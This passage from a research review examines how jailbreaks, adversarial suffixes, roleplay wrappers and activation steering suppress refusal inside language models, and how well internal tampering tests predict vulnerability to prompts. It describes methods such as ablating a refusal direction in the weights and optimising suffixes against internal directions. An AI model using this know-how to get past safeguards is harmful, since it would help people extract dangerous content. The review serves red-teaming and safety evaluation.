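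How long the push lasts also matters. Experiments on flat regions usually change one token and measure the effect on the next prediction, whereas most steering experiments repeat the push at token after token. Later positions read from earlier ones, so repeated pushes leave the model with less undisturbed information to use. Gu and colleagues found that success rates rose as they pushed through longer answers, and that the model's predictions drifted further from normal with each token. But a single push into the refusal basin was enough for Llama 3 8B, and Zhu and Zhu found that steering one token could preserve much of the effect of steering them all.

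A perturbation experiment is a good test of local sensitivity because the researcher sets the exact size and direction of the push, can compare it with random controls, and knows that it caused the change in the output. But the experiment can't show that any input would move the activations in the same way. No prompt can add the same random vector at every token, for example. Of the experiments described here, only those of Janiak and colleagues move between the activations of two real prompts, and there may be no prompt that produces the activations in between.

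Stability under small pushes to its activations is equally weak evidence that a model will resist prompts. Error correction can pull a displaced activation back, but a prompt determines where the activation starts. If a jailbreak prompt starts it in the compliance basin, the same correction would help keep it there. Finlayson and colleagues drew most of their natural activations from ordinary documents, so their results don't show whether the strange strings in some jailbreak prompts produce activations inside or outside these basins.

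## What successful adversarial prompts do inside a language model

A jailbreak prompt can stop a refusal only by changing the model's activations, because it does not change the weights. Researchers can record the activations during a successful attack and compare how they change with how an intervention changes them. Most use the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues for this comparison.

### Finding the refusal direction

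Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. They measured this at every layer for each template token after the user's instruction, by which point the model has read the whole request but not begun to answer. Each combination of layer and token gave one candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160. They tested the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other effect.

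The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the direction made refusals much rarer and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, sometimes with invented reasons. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction strongly affects whether a model refuses, but other mechanisms may also contribute. The researchers also built the ablation into the weights, which has exactly the same effect as ablating during a run. The altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. These models could evidently still resist harmful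 requests without the direction. The Qwen models showed no such gap between results with and without a system prompt.

Arditi and colleagues also say they don't know what the direction represents. It could be refusal itself, or an idea such as harm or danger that leads to refusal.

### One suffix on a small model

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues examined one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

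The similarity was high for the plain instructions and dropped to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix. It stayed high with random suffixes, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction attended mainly to the instruction on a plain request. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less along the refusal direction. This suggests that the suffix works by drawing attention away from the harmful words, so the refusal signal never builds up. Directional ablation would produce the same result by deleting the signal.

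The evidence for that account comes from one suffix and one small model, as the researchers acknowledge, and it is also correlational. The refusal direction separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers, so any successful attack might lower the activation along that direction, however the attack works. A stronger test is to restore the direction during the attack.

### Putting the direction back

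*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on three chat models, using 400 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. GCG produces adversarial suffixes, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite requests, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the fourth attack was a set of human-written jailbreaks.

They first compared directions. For each attack, they kept the prompts that succeeded and measured how the attack had shifted the average activation at each layer. In all but the earliest layers, all four shifts pointed away from refusal, with a much higher cosine similarity to the negative of the refusal direction than to a random direction. However, keeping only the prompts that the model answered made some shift away from refusal likely in advance.

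Then they reran the successful attacks with the refusal component reset to its usual value for harmful requests:

h′ = h − r rᵀh + r̄

Here r is the refusal direction, with length 1, and r̄ is the average component along r for the same requests without an attack. If harmful requests have an average component of 2 without an attack and an attacked prompt has a component of 0.5, the reset adds 1.5 along r and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The success rates of all four attacks fell sharply, and the researchers saw no loss in the quality of the model's text. They conclude that ablating the refusal direction is a universal mechanism of adversarial attacks.

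The experiment supports only the weaker claim that these attacks can't succeed while the refusal component stays at its normal level for harmful requests. It doesn't show that they succeed by lowering this component, because a strong enough push along the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a harmless question about yoga. Resetting the component might therefore cause a refusal whatever the attack had done. A useful control would apply the same reset to harmless requests disguised in the same way. If the model refused those too, the reset would be acting as a general push towards refusal.

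*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows why this control matters. It studies the prefill jailbreak, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. The researchers added a direction for harm back into Qwen2.5-1.5B at every position of the response. With the best settings, the model again refused 71–83% of harmful requests, but it also refused 40–50% of benign requests under the same attack. A monitor that read the same representation without changing it flagged every harmful request and no benign ones. The representation still distinguished the two kinds of request, but adding one fixed vector was too crude to make the model refuse only the harmful ones.

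### Breaking refusal into features

A single direction may combine several features. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the ten autoencoder features closest to the refusal direction from each layer. Of these, they kept the 20 that they estimated had the greatest effect on the first word of the answer. The models complied with harmful requests when these features were clamped, meaning that their activity was multiplied by a negative number.

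Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and clamping these prevented more refusals than clamping the features specific to one category. They therefore call the shared ones refusal features and the others harm features. Clamping only the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, whereas clamping 100 times as many random features cut it by 5% and 19%. This is causal evidence that the harm features feed into a later refusal signal.

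They then compared plain harmful requests that the model refused with versions reworded to look innocent. The table shows how much less active the features were on the reworded versions.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, successful jailbreaks | 73% | 40% |
| Refusal features, failed jailbreaks | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, successful jailbreaks | 49% | 10% |
| Harm features, failed jailbreaks | 30% | 5% |

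The failed jailbreaks are a useful comparison because they also involve rewording. In both models, the refusal features fell about four times as far when the attack worked as when it failed. In Llama, unlike the other model, even successful jailbreaks hardly changed the harm features.

Yeo and colleagues also tested suffixes that present a request as fiction or satire. These lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, the refusal features dropped steeply at a single word of the suffix, and clamping the harm features then lowered the refusal features only slightly more. The word and the clamp may block the same connection between harm and refusal, or the refusal features may already have been too low to fall much more.

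The clamping experiments show that these features can control refusal. The comparisons of prompts show only a correlation, and a causal test would require raising the features again during an attack. The search also started from features close to the refusal direction, so it could not have found a jailbreak mechanism that lies elsewhere.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. They compared activations at two positions. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens that follow the instruction, requests clustered by whether the model refused them. The two positions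 therefore give separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". A simple push towards refusing would favour "No". Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

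The result for harmfulness is convincing because the steering moved the answer away from the word a refusing model would be more likely to give. The result for refusal is harder to interpret, since "No" could mean either that the model's judgement hadn't changed or that the steering made negative words more likely.

Jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal strong. Similarly, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that jailbreak types differed in how much they reduced the harmfulness signal, and that a small reduction did not necessarily mean a low success rate.

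*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the two directions to compare three families of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the pattern for successful attacks at a late layer of the Llama model. The pattern in Qwen was similar.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
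| PAIR (rewriting) | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack (request disguised as code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

With DAN and PAIR, the model's activations contained a harm signal while it was writing the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues think this signal comes too late to change the answer, and they designed a training method to link the two signals.

This is the most direct evidence against a universal mechanism, and it conflicts with what Yu and colleagues found for PAIR. In their experiment PAIR moved activations away from refusal, while in the *HARC* analysis the refusal signal stayed active. Where the signals were measured may explain part of the conflict. Yu and colleagues measured at the last token of the user's turn and describe their direction as a predictor of harmfulness. If that token is the end of the request, their direction is closer to what Zhao and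 colleagues call harmfulness, which PAIR lowers in both studies. But this would not explain the results for human-written jailbreaks, which also lowered the signal in Yu and colleagues' experiment, while DAN, a human-written attack, left harmfulness intact in *HARC*.

With PAIR, the model complied even though its refusal signal was active, so that signal alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause a refusal. The signal measured at that layer may not control the answer, or a refusal may also require the harmfulness signal. A rewritten request may also be less openly harmful than the original, in which case a weaker harmfulness signal is partly accurate.

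Chua and colleagues base this comparison on measured activations. They do not restore either signal, and they leave out gradient-based suffixes such as GCG. They show that attacks look different inside the model, but interventions are needed to test whether each attack succeeds because of the signal it suppresses.

### Reversing the effect of roleplay

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used measurement and intervention to study attacks that wrap a request in a persona, a scenario and instructions. They tested four of these wrappers on three model families and two sets of harmful requests. For each harmful request, they wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and put both in the same wrapper.

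This pairing avoids a weakness of Mishra and colleagues' many-example experiment, where the measured distances could include changes unrelated to refusal. When harmful and benign requests share a wrapper, subtracting the average activation for one group from the average for the other removes most of the wrapper's effect on both.

Let r be the harmful-minus-benign difference without roleplay, and δ the same difference with roleplay. The researchers measure how much of the original difference survives:

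ρ = δᵀr / ‖r‖²

If r = (3, 4) and roleplay reduces the difference to δ = (1.5, 2), then ρ = 12.5/25 = 0.5. If roleplay instead rotates the difference to δ = (4, −3), its length is still 5, but ρ is 0 because δ is perpendicular to r.

When roleplay overcame a refusal, the difference stayed strong at the tokens of the request but weakened at the template tokens just before the answer. Where the model answered some roleplay requests and refused others, the difference at the template tokens was weaker for those it answered. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. It resembles the DAN pattern in the *HARC* analysis, and roleplay prompts modelled on an automated attack produced a similar pattern.

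The researchers then tried to reverse the change. One intervention shifted the activations just before the answer toward those of prompts without a given part of the wrapper, by the average difference between prompts with and without it. Another replaced those activations with ones recorded from the same request without that part. Selected interventions restored refusal on requests the researchers had not used to design them.

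Replacing activations is a better test than resetting a component to its average over harmful requests. Each harmful request receives activations from its own run, and each benign request receives benign ones, so the intervention doesn't push every request towards refusal. The researchers also ran the interventions on the benign requests to check that the answers remained useful. But because a replacement transfers everything the activations contain, it shows only that the change just before the answer matters, not that the refusal direction is responsible.

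A part of a wrapper that had little effect alone could also have a large effect when other parts were present. Simple addition could explain this without any complicated interaction between the parts inside the model. In the additive formula of Bigelow and colleagues, each contribution shifts the log-odds, and a shift that changes almost nothing far from the tipping point can change the answer near it.

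### Routes around refusal

An attack might leave the refusal signals active but make them irrelevant by sending the computation along other paths. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, using graphs that map how strongly features at one stage of a run influence features at later stages. They compared the graphs of 30 pairs of prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat, each made up of one benign prompt and one attack.

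Four attacks succeeded. Success correlated with how much the strongest paths in the benign graph changed under attack (r = 0.46), but not with how many of the features active for the benign prompt lost more than half their activity. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful attacks bypass the safety features instead of turning them off.

The baseline undermines that conclusion. The benign prompts asked about topics such as cooking techniques and gravity, which would not be expected to activate refusal features, so an attack had no refusal signal to suppress. The suppression count was zero for 23 of the 30 pairs. Testing whether an attack suppresses refusal requires comparing it with the same harmful request in plain form, as Arditi et al., Yu et al. and Yeo et al. did.

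Wagle and colleagues also removed the three features that had risen most in each successful attack, but the model still did not refuse in any of the four cases. These features made up only about 15% of the newly active total, and removing them is a different test from restoring a missing refusal signal. An extension to 500 further pairs was inconclusive because the paired prompts had so little in common that the path measure was zero for all of them. Rerouting remains a reasonable hypothesis, especially for attacks that lead from an innocent topic to a harmful one, as all four successful attacks did.

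### Several refusal directions, and a prompt aimed at one of them

The explanation that every attack reduces activation along the refusal direction depends on there being only one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used gradients, rather than averaged activations, to find vectors that cause refusals when added and stop them when ablated, without disturbing answers to harmless requests.

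They found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination of its basis vectors with non-negative weights, so if b₁ and b₂ both control refusal, 2b₁ + b₂ should too. Success rates varied more as they added dimensions, and larger Qwen models seemed to support higher-dimensional cones.

The basis vectors may not be separate mechanisms, even though they are at right angles. Suppose a later layer adds half of the component along v to the component along r. Ablating v doesn't immediately change the component along r, but makes it smaller after that layer. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence between the standard refusal direction and a new one at right angles to it. The harmful steering features that Korznikov and colleagues found may work the same way.

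Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, calling two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still broke refusals far more often than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate kept rising as they ablated more of these directions together, and four were enough to exceed the standard direction's rate. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers gave no such gain.

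This is good evidence that refusal has more than one internal control. The controls may be less distinct than they look, because the search trained every direction towards the same target answers, which the researchers had generated with the standard direction. But if there are several, restoring one might bring back refusal even after an attack that worked through another, which is another reason to read the restoration result of Yu and colleagues cautiously.

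Wollschläger and colleagues then tested whether a prompt could change the model's activation along one of the new directions. They used GCG to search for suffixes, with an added objective that rewarded lower activation along the first independent direction. The suffixes lowered this activation substantially and overcame the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

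Most of the other experiments start with a jailbreak and look for its effect inside the model. Here the researchers started with an internal direction and found text that suppressed it, which is the order a safety tester would need. The vector and the suffixes had matching success rates, which suggests that they exploit the same weakness. This does not prove it, because the search also rewarded a compliant opening to the answer, and that objective can produce working suffixes by itself. Restoring the direction while the suffixes are in place, with harmless requests as a control, would show how much of the suffixes' success depends on suppressing it.

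## Whether internal tests predict vulnerability to prompts, model by model

Wollschläger and colleagues matched an internal direction with a set of working suffixes in a single model. A tester who compares models wants to know whether the models most vulnerable to internal attacks are also the most vulnerable to prompts.

### Sixty-five versions of one model

Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to make it unlearn hazardous biology. For each method, they saved eight checkpoints, or copies of the model from different stages of training, and they added one published model for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which the original model scored 70% and guessing gives 25%. They measured an attack's success by the number of points it added to an unlearned model's score.

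Five attacks changed only the input. Two used gradients to search for strings of tokens, one searched for strings that read like likely text, one had a second language model write a suffix, and one was a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two of these shifted activations, one at the token embeddings and the other at layer 5. Both shifts were limited in size and applied only to the tokens of a fixed line that introduces the questions. The remaining four changed the weights: one pruned 15% of them, one briefly fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia articles ("benign" fine-tuning), and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

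Every attack had to work on all questions at once, so one that only forced a chosen output, as Fort's perturbations did, would not count as recovering knowledge.

Some unlearning methods damage the whole model, so Che and colleagues gave each model an unlearning score:

score = (drop on WMDP-Bio − drop in general ability) / (0.70 − 0.25)

For ELM, a method that trains a model to imitate ignorance, the two drops are 0.46 and 0.033, so the score is 0.95. The table shows each method's highest-scoring checkpoint.

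| Unlearning method | No attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
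| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

For five of the eight methods, the best input attack recovered only one or two points, so any correlation with input attacks depends heavily on a few methods. Some of the differences between models may also be noise.

### How closely activation attacks track prompts

Che and colleagues first asked how many separate kinds of robustness the 11 attacks measure. They put the results in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each attack, then ran a principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of columns that account for most of the differences between rows. If a single component explained all the variation, one number per model would predict the outcome of every attack. If the attacks varied equally and independently, three components would explain only about 27% of it.

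Che and colleagues subtracted the average from each column and multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score. Because the analysis squares these values, a model with a score of 0.96 counted about 11 times as much as one with 0.09. Three components explained 89% of the variation, which they take as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

I'd expect much of that figure to come from fine-tuning. 

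Attacks with large effects dominate this kind of analysis unless the researcher rescales the effects. Fine-tuning recovered many times as much knowledge as the prompts did, and the first component mainly separated the two attacks that used fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks.

Correlations between pairs of attacks are more direct evidence. Across the 65 models, correlations among the input attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering attacks correlated less strongly and less consistently, both with each other and with the input attacks. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, lists weighted correlations with the best input attack of 0.58 for embedding attacks and 0.66 for latent attacks. These second-hand figures fit the paper's own description of clear positive correlations.

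A correlation of 0.66 accounts for 44% of the variation, so knowing how a model fared under the latent attack, which optimises a change to the activations, would reduce the typical error in predicting the best input attack's result by only about a quarter (√(1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.75). In the same summary, the correlations are higher for pruning (0.87) and benign fine-tuning (0.84), even though neither targets the hidden knowledge. This suggests that the correlations mostly reflect how easily any disturbance undoes the unlearning. If they reflected a weakness specific to certain activations, the activation attacks would more likely be the better predictors.

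### Fewer independent models than it seems

The 65 models are closely related. Eight checkpoints from one training run share a method, a data set and most of their training history, and the stage of training can affect how well every attack works. An attack can recover only about 9 points on a checkpoint that still scores 61%, but 40 on a later one that scores 30%. The success of different attacks could therefore rise and fall together over a run even if the attacks worked in unrelated ways. Weighting by unlearning score gives the early checkpoints less influence but doesn't make the rest independent.

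If 65 independent models gave a correlation of 0.66, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.78. With eight independent models, it would run from −0.08 to 0.93. The appropriate width is somewhere in between, because checkpoints from one run are related but not identical. Che and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote and use their p-values only as a rough guide.

They handled it better in a second analysis, which predicted the success of the strongest input attack from the results of a few other attacks. They fitted the prediction with all models from one unlearning method left out, tested it on those models, and repeated this for each method. With three predictors, the share of variation explained (R²) was 0.77 using only input attacks and 0.82 when the predictors could include tampering attacks.

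Both figures come from the best combination of predictors. With one input attack left out, there are 10 ways to choose three of the other five, but 165 once the six tampering attacks are added. The larger set includes all the original combinations, so its best result could not be worse and would probably be a little better by luck. The embedding attack appears in two of the five combinations with the smallest errors, and the latent attack in none. Tampering attacks also did not consistently improve predictions of the average result across input attacks, as opposed to the result of the strongest one.

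Che and colleagues reasonably argue that the test understates the value of tampering attacks. The two strongest input attacks are similar, with a correlation of 0.88, so each predicts the other unusually well, and a truly new attack might resemble neither. But they also suggest that tampering attacks add information because they work through different mechanisms, which fits poorly with their reading of the principal components.

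### Chat models that break the pattern

Because recovering unlearned facts differs from overcoming a refusal, Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and the five input attacks.

The jailbreak results are mixed, and nine models are too few to settle whether internal tests predict vulnerability to prompts. Even if the models were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the latent attack's 0.66 would fall just short. The tampering attacks did correlate with Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs.

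Mishra and colleagues provide a clearer exception. They used 572 harmful requests to compare steering away from refusal with a simple text attack that forces the first word of the answer. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
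| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

Latent adversarial training stopped the text attack completely but barely reduced the success of steering. The two Llama-3-8B models would have looked almost equally vulnerable if judged by steering alone.

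Mishra and colleagues judged success by matching phrases in the answers, as they did in their many-example experiment. Their success rate of 0.397 for Llama-3.1-8B without any attack looks high compared with the 0.18 that Gu and colleagues measured on different requests, using a language model as judge. Errors in phrase matching mostly inflate success rates, so the 0.910 is less certain than the 0.000.

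The zero also comes from only one weak attack. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports eight stronger prompt attacks on a model labelled LAT, which may not be the same checkpoint. Two of them never succeeded, but the other six succeeded on 47% to 100% of requests. One of the two that failed had a 100% success rate on ordinary Llama 3 8B. The measured success rate on a single model can therefore range from 0% to 100% depending on the prompt attack, and a better attack might close the gap between steering and prompts in the Llama comparison.

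Similar gaps occur outside language models. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) tested models that take networks of connected items as input, and attacked them by changing the connections. In three of these models, changing the internal representation directly had high success rates even where the input attack was weak.

### How the correlation and the exceptions can both hold

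A correlation of 0.66 allows large prediction errors for individual models. Suppose the success rate of prompt attacks varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Predicting that rate from the latent attack leaves errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the success rate will be at least 30 points lower than predicted for about one model in 44.

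The hardened Llama model was also trained specifically for robustness, so a pattern found among models without such training may not hold for it. Of the toy networks with the same internal distance, the one whose activations moved less in response to its inputs needed a much larger input change to flip its output. Safety training might similarly make it harder for prompts to push a model's activations across the internal boundary between refusing and answering, without moving the boundary itself.

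The internal attacks differed too. Che and colleagues limited the size of their perturbations and applied them to one line of the prompt, which is closer to what a change of wording could do. Mishra and colleagues steered every token, at a strength chosen to break refusals. Their success rates were 0.910 to 1.000 across all seven models, too high to show which models were more resistant. Weaker steering might have revealed a difference between the hardened model and the original.

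### What a better test would need

The most important improvement would be to study unrelated models from different families, either using one version from each family or leaving out whole families when testing a prediction. About 16 independent models would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.66, and about 85 would be needed for a correlation of 0.3. Che and colleagues name their reliance on a single base model as a limitation.

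The internal attack should produce a graded result, such as the smallest push that flips the answer, measured as a fraction of the activation's norm. The prompt tests should use several strong attacks adapted to each model, including multi-turn attacks, and a judge should check the answers for harmful content. The analysis should also account for each model's behavior without an attack, to separate differences in robustness from differences in how much harmful behavior is left for an attack to elicit.

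*TamperBench* (2026) applies nine attacks that tamper with weights or activations to 21 open-weight models, including base models, chat models and hardened versions, and tunes each attack to each model. Adding strong prompt attacks on the same models would let researchers compare vulnerability to tampering with vulnerability to prompts across a much broader set than the relatives of one Llama model.

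Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) show why the prompt attacks need to be varied. They tested eight unlearning methods in three model families. One simple prompt attack, which put irrelevant text before the question, brought an ELM model back to 57.3% accuracy. The best of Che and colleagues' five input attacks brought their ELM model to only 38%. The two models may differ, but the gap suggests that testing with five attacks, some requiring heavy computation, can miss a simple one that works much better.

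### Fine-tuning as a margin of safety

Fine-tuning attacks may give an upper limit on what prompts can do. For each model, Che and colleagues took the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers. It matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, its success is not evidence that activation attacks and prompts share a weakness.

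The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack known only to its affiliated researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The five exceptions show that the limit is only a pattern in the data. So does the jailbreak test, where tampering attacks generally did not exceed Cascade's success.

The limit is also loose. Representation rerouting resisted prompts better than RMU (28% vs. 34%) but resisted tampering less well (66% vs. 57%). OwnYourAI lists a correlation of −0.16 between the better fine-tuning attack and the best input attack. Fine-tuning may therefore show how badly a model could behave in the worst case without showing which of two models is safer to deploy when users can only send prompts.

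Fine-tuning on biology papers could teach a model the answers, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that tests of unlearning should add as little new information to the model as possible. In this case, though, a single training step on 64 extracts from non-hazardous biology papers raised scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and so little text is unlikely to have taught the model that much.

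Che and colleagues compare their approach to structural engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times larger than any it is expected to bear. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the same experiments, Casper recommends testing even closed models with fine-tuning attacks. He argues that a model's ability to withstand a few rounds of fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

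Nearly every closed model would currently fail this test, including any that resist prompts well. TAR was the only method to resist most of the fine-tuning attacks, but its models often had trouble writing fluently. Casper says the best current defences withstand only dozens of fine-tuning examples.

Mishra and colleagues recommend that testers report internal and prompt vulnerability separately. Developers could still use fine-tuning as a stress test, provided they don't treat a failure as proof that a working prompt exists. Activation attacks are milder, so they could be a more discriminating test, but they offer less protection against unexpectedly strong prompts. According to OwnYourAI's figures, the latent attack outperformed only 72% of the input attacks, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated more than a quarter of them.

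## What steering for other purposes does to resistance against prompt attacks

Comparing models can show that internal fragility and vulnerability to prompts tend to occur together, but not that one contributes to the other. To test whether it does, researchers can change the activations of a single model and then attack it with prompts. In most of the experiments below, a developer steers a chat model for a harmless purpose, and an outsider who can only send prompts tries to jailbreak it. Korznikov and colleagues had already overcome refusals by steering alone, so the new question is how much easier steering makes it to jailbreak the model with prompts.

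### Steering for compliance and for JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models with two vectors built only from harmless requests. To build the compliance vector, they paired 100 ordinary instructions with answers that began by refusing and answers that began by agreeing. To build the JSON vector, they compared requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a format that programs can read. In Gemma-7B, compliance steering cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

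Steering also made the models answer more harmful requests, even without a jailbreak. Compliance steering raised the rate from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B, and JSON steering raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B. Xiong and colleagues also ran three automated attacks (CoP, PAIR and TAP) that rewrite a request in response to the model's replies. The table shows the success rates for Llama-2-7B.

| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
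|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The increases for CoP are too large to be due to chance. Any one of the other increases could be, since PAIR's gain from JSON steering is two requests, but all four are in the same direction.

The compliance result is not very surprising, because the vector is close to the reverse of a refusal direction. Xiong and colleagues also chose its strength partly because it produced few refusals on a set of harmful questions, a criterion that a developer who only wanted a more helpful model would have no reason to use. The effect of JSON steering is more interesting but less certain. On a second set of harmful requests, JSON steering lowered refusals by 2 to 15 percentage points according to one automatic judge and by 3 to 5 according to another.

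In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues report that compliance steering on Llama-3-8B raises the jailbreak success rate from 4% to 36% on plain requests (32 points) and from 73% to 93% under CoP (20 points). The gain is also larger without the attack in log-odds (2.6 against 1.6), which allow for the ceiling at 100%. The paper calls steering a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks, but in these figures the effects of steering and the attack at most add up, as those of steering and in-context examples do in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues.

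Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering weakens resistance by changing the first few tokens of the answer. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. If safety training mainly affects the opening, a vector can lead to a harmful answer just by making "Sorry" less likely, because the model continues from the opening it has written. To support this, they measured how much steering changed the model's predictions at each token of existing answers. The change was largest at the first few tokens and then levelled off.

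This fits Zhu and Zhu's finding that steering a single token can preserve much of the effect. But the measure records only how much the predictions changed, not whether they moved away from refusal. JSON steering should change the first token of the response to any request, harmful or not, because a JSON answer usually starts with a bracket. A better test would be to steer only after the opening, which should do little harm if this account is right.

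Xiong and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of Llama-3-8B's activations. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful prompts to the harmless side of the map, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. But on the second set of harmful requests, JSON steering lowered the model's refusal rate by only 2 or 3 points, depending on the judge, while compliance steering lowered it by 14 or 56. A prompt's position on the map is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse it.

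### How a small overlap shrinks the margin

A vector meant for something else can weaken refusal if it points partly against the refusal direction. Let r be the refusal direction and v the steering vector, both of length 1, so that rᵀv is their cosine similarity. If the cosine is −0.3 and the developer adds v at strength 5, the refusal component becomes

rᵀ(h + 5v) = rᵀh + 5 × (−0.3) = rᵀh − 1.5

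A random vector of the same length would typically change the component by only about 0.08 in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

The effect of a 1.5 drop in the component on refusal depends on the component's starting value. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component is above 2. A plain harmful request produces a component of 4, and adding a jailbreak prompt to the same request lowers the component to 3.

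| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4 (refuses) | 2.5 (refuses) |
| Jailbreak prompt | 3 (refuses) | 1.5 (answers) |

Neither the steering nor the jailbreak alone gets the model to answer, but the two together do. A developer who tested the steered model only on plain requests would find nothing wrong. A stronger vector, such as the compliance vector, could also push the plain request below 2.

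### Steering personality traits

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for this pattern in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested it on 100 harmful requests. They sent the requests on their own and inside two fixed templates, one that forbids the usual phrases of a refusal and one that dictates the first sentence of the answer.

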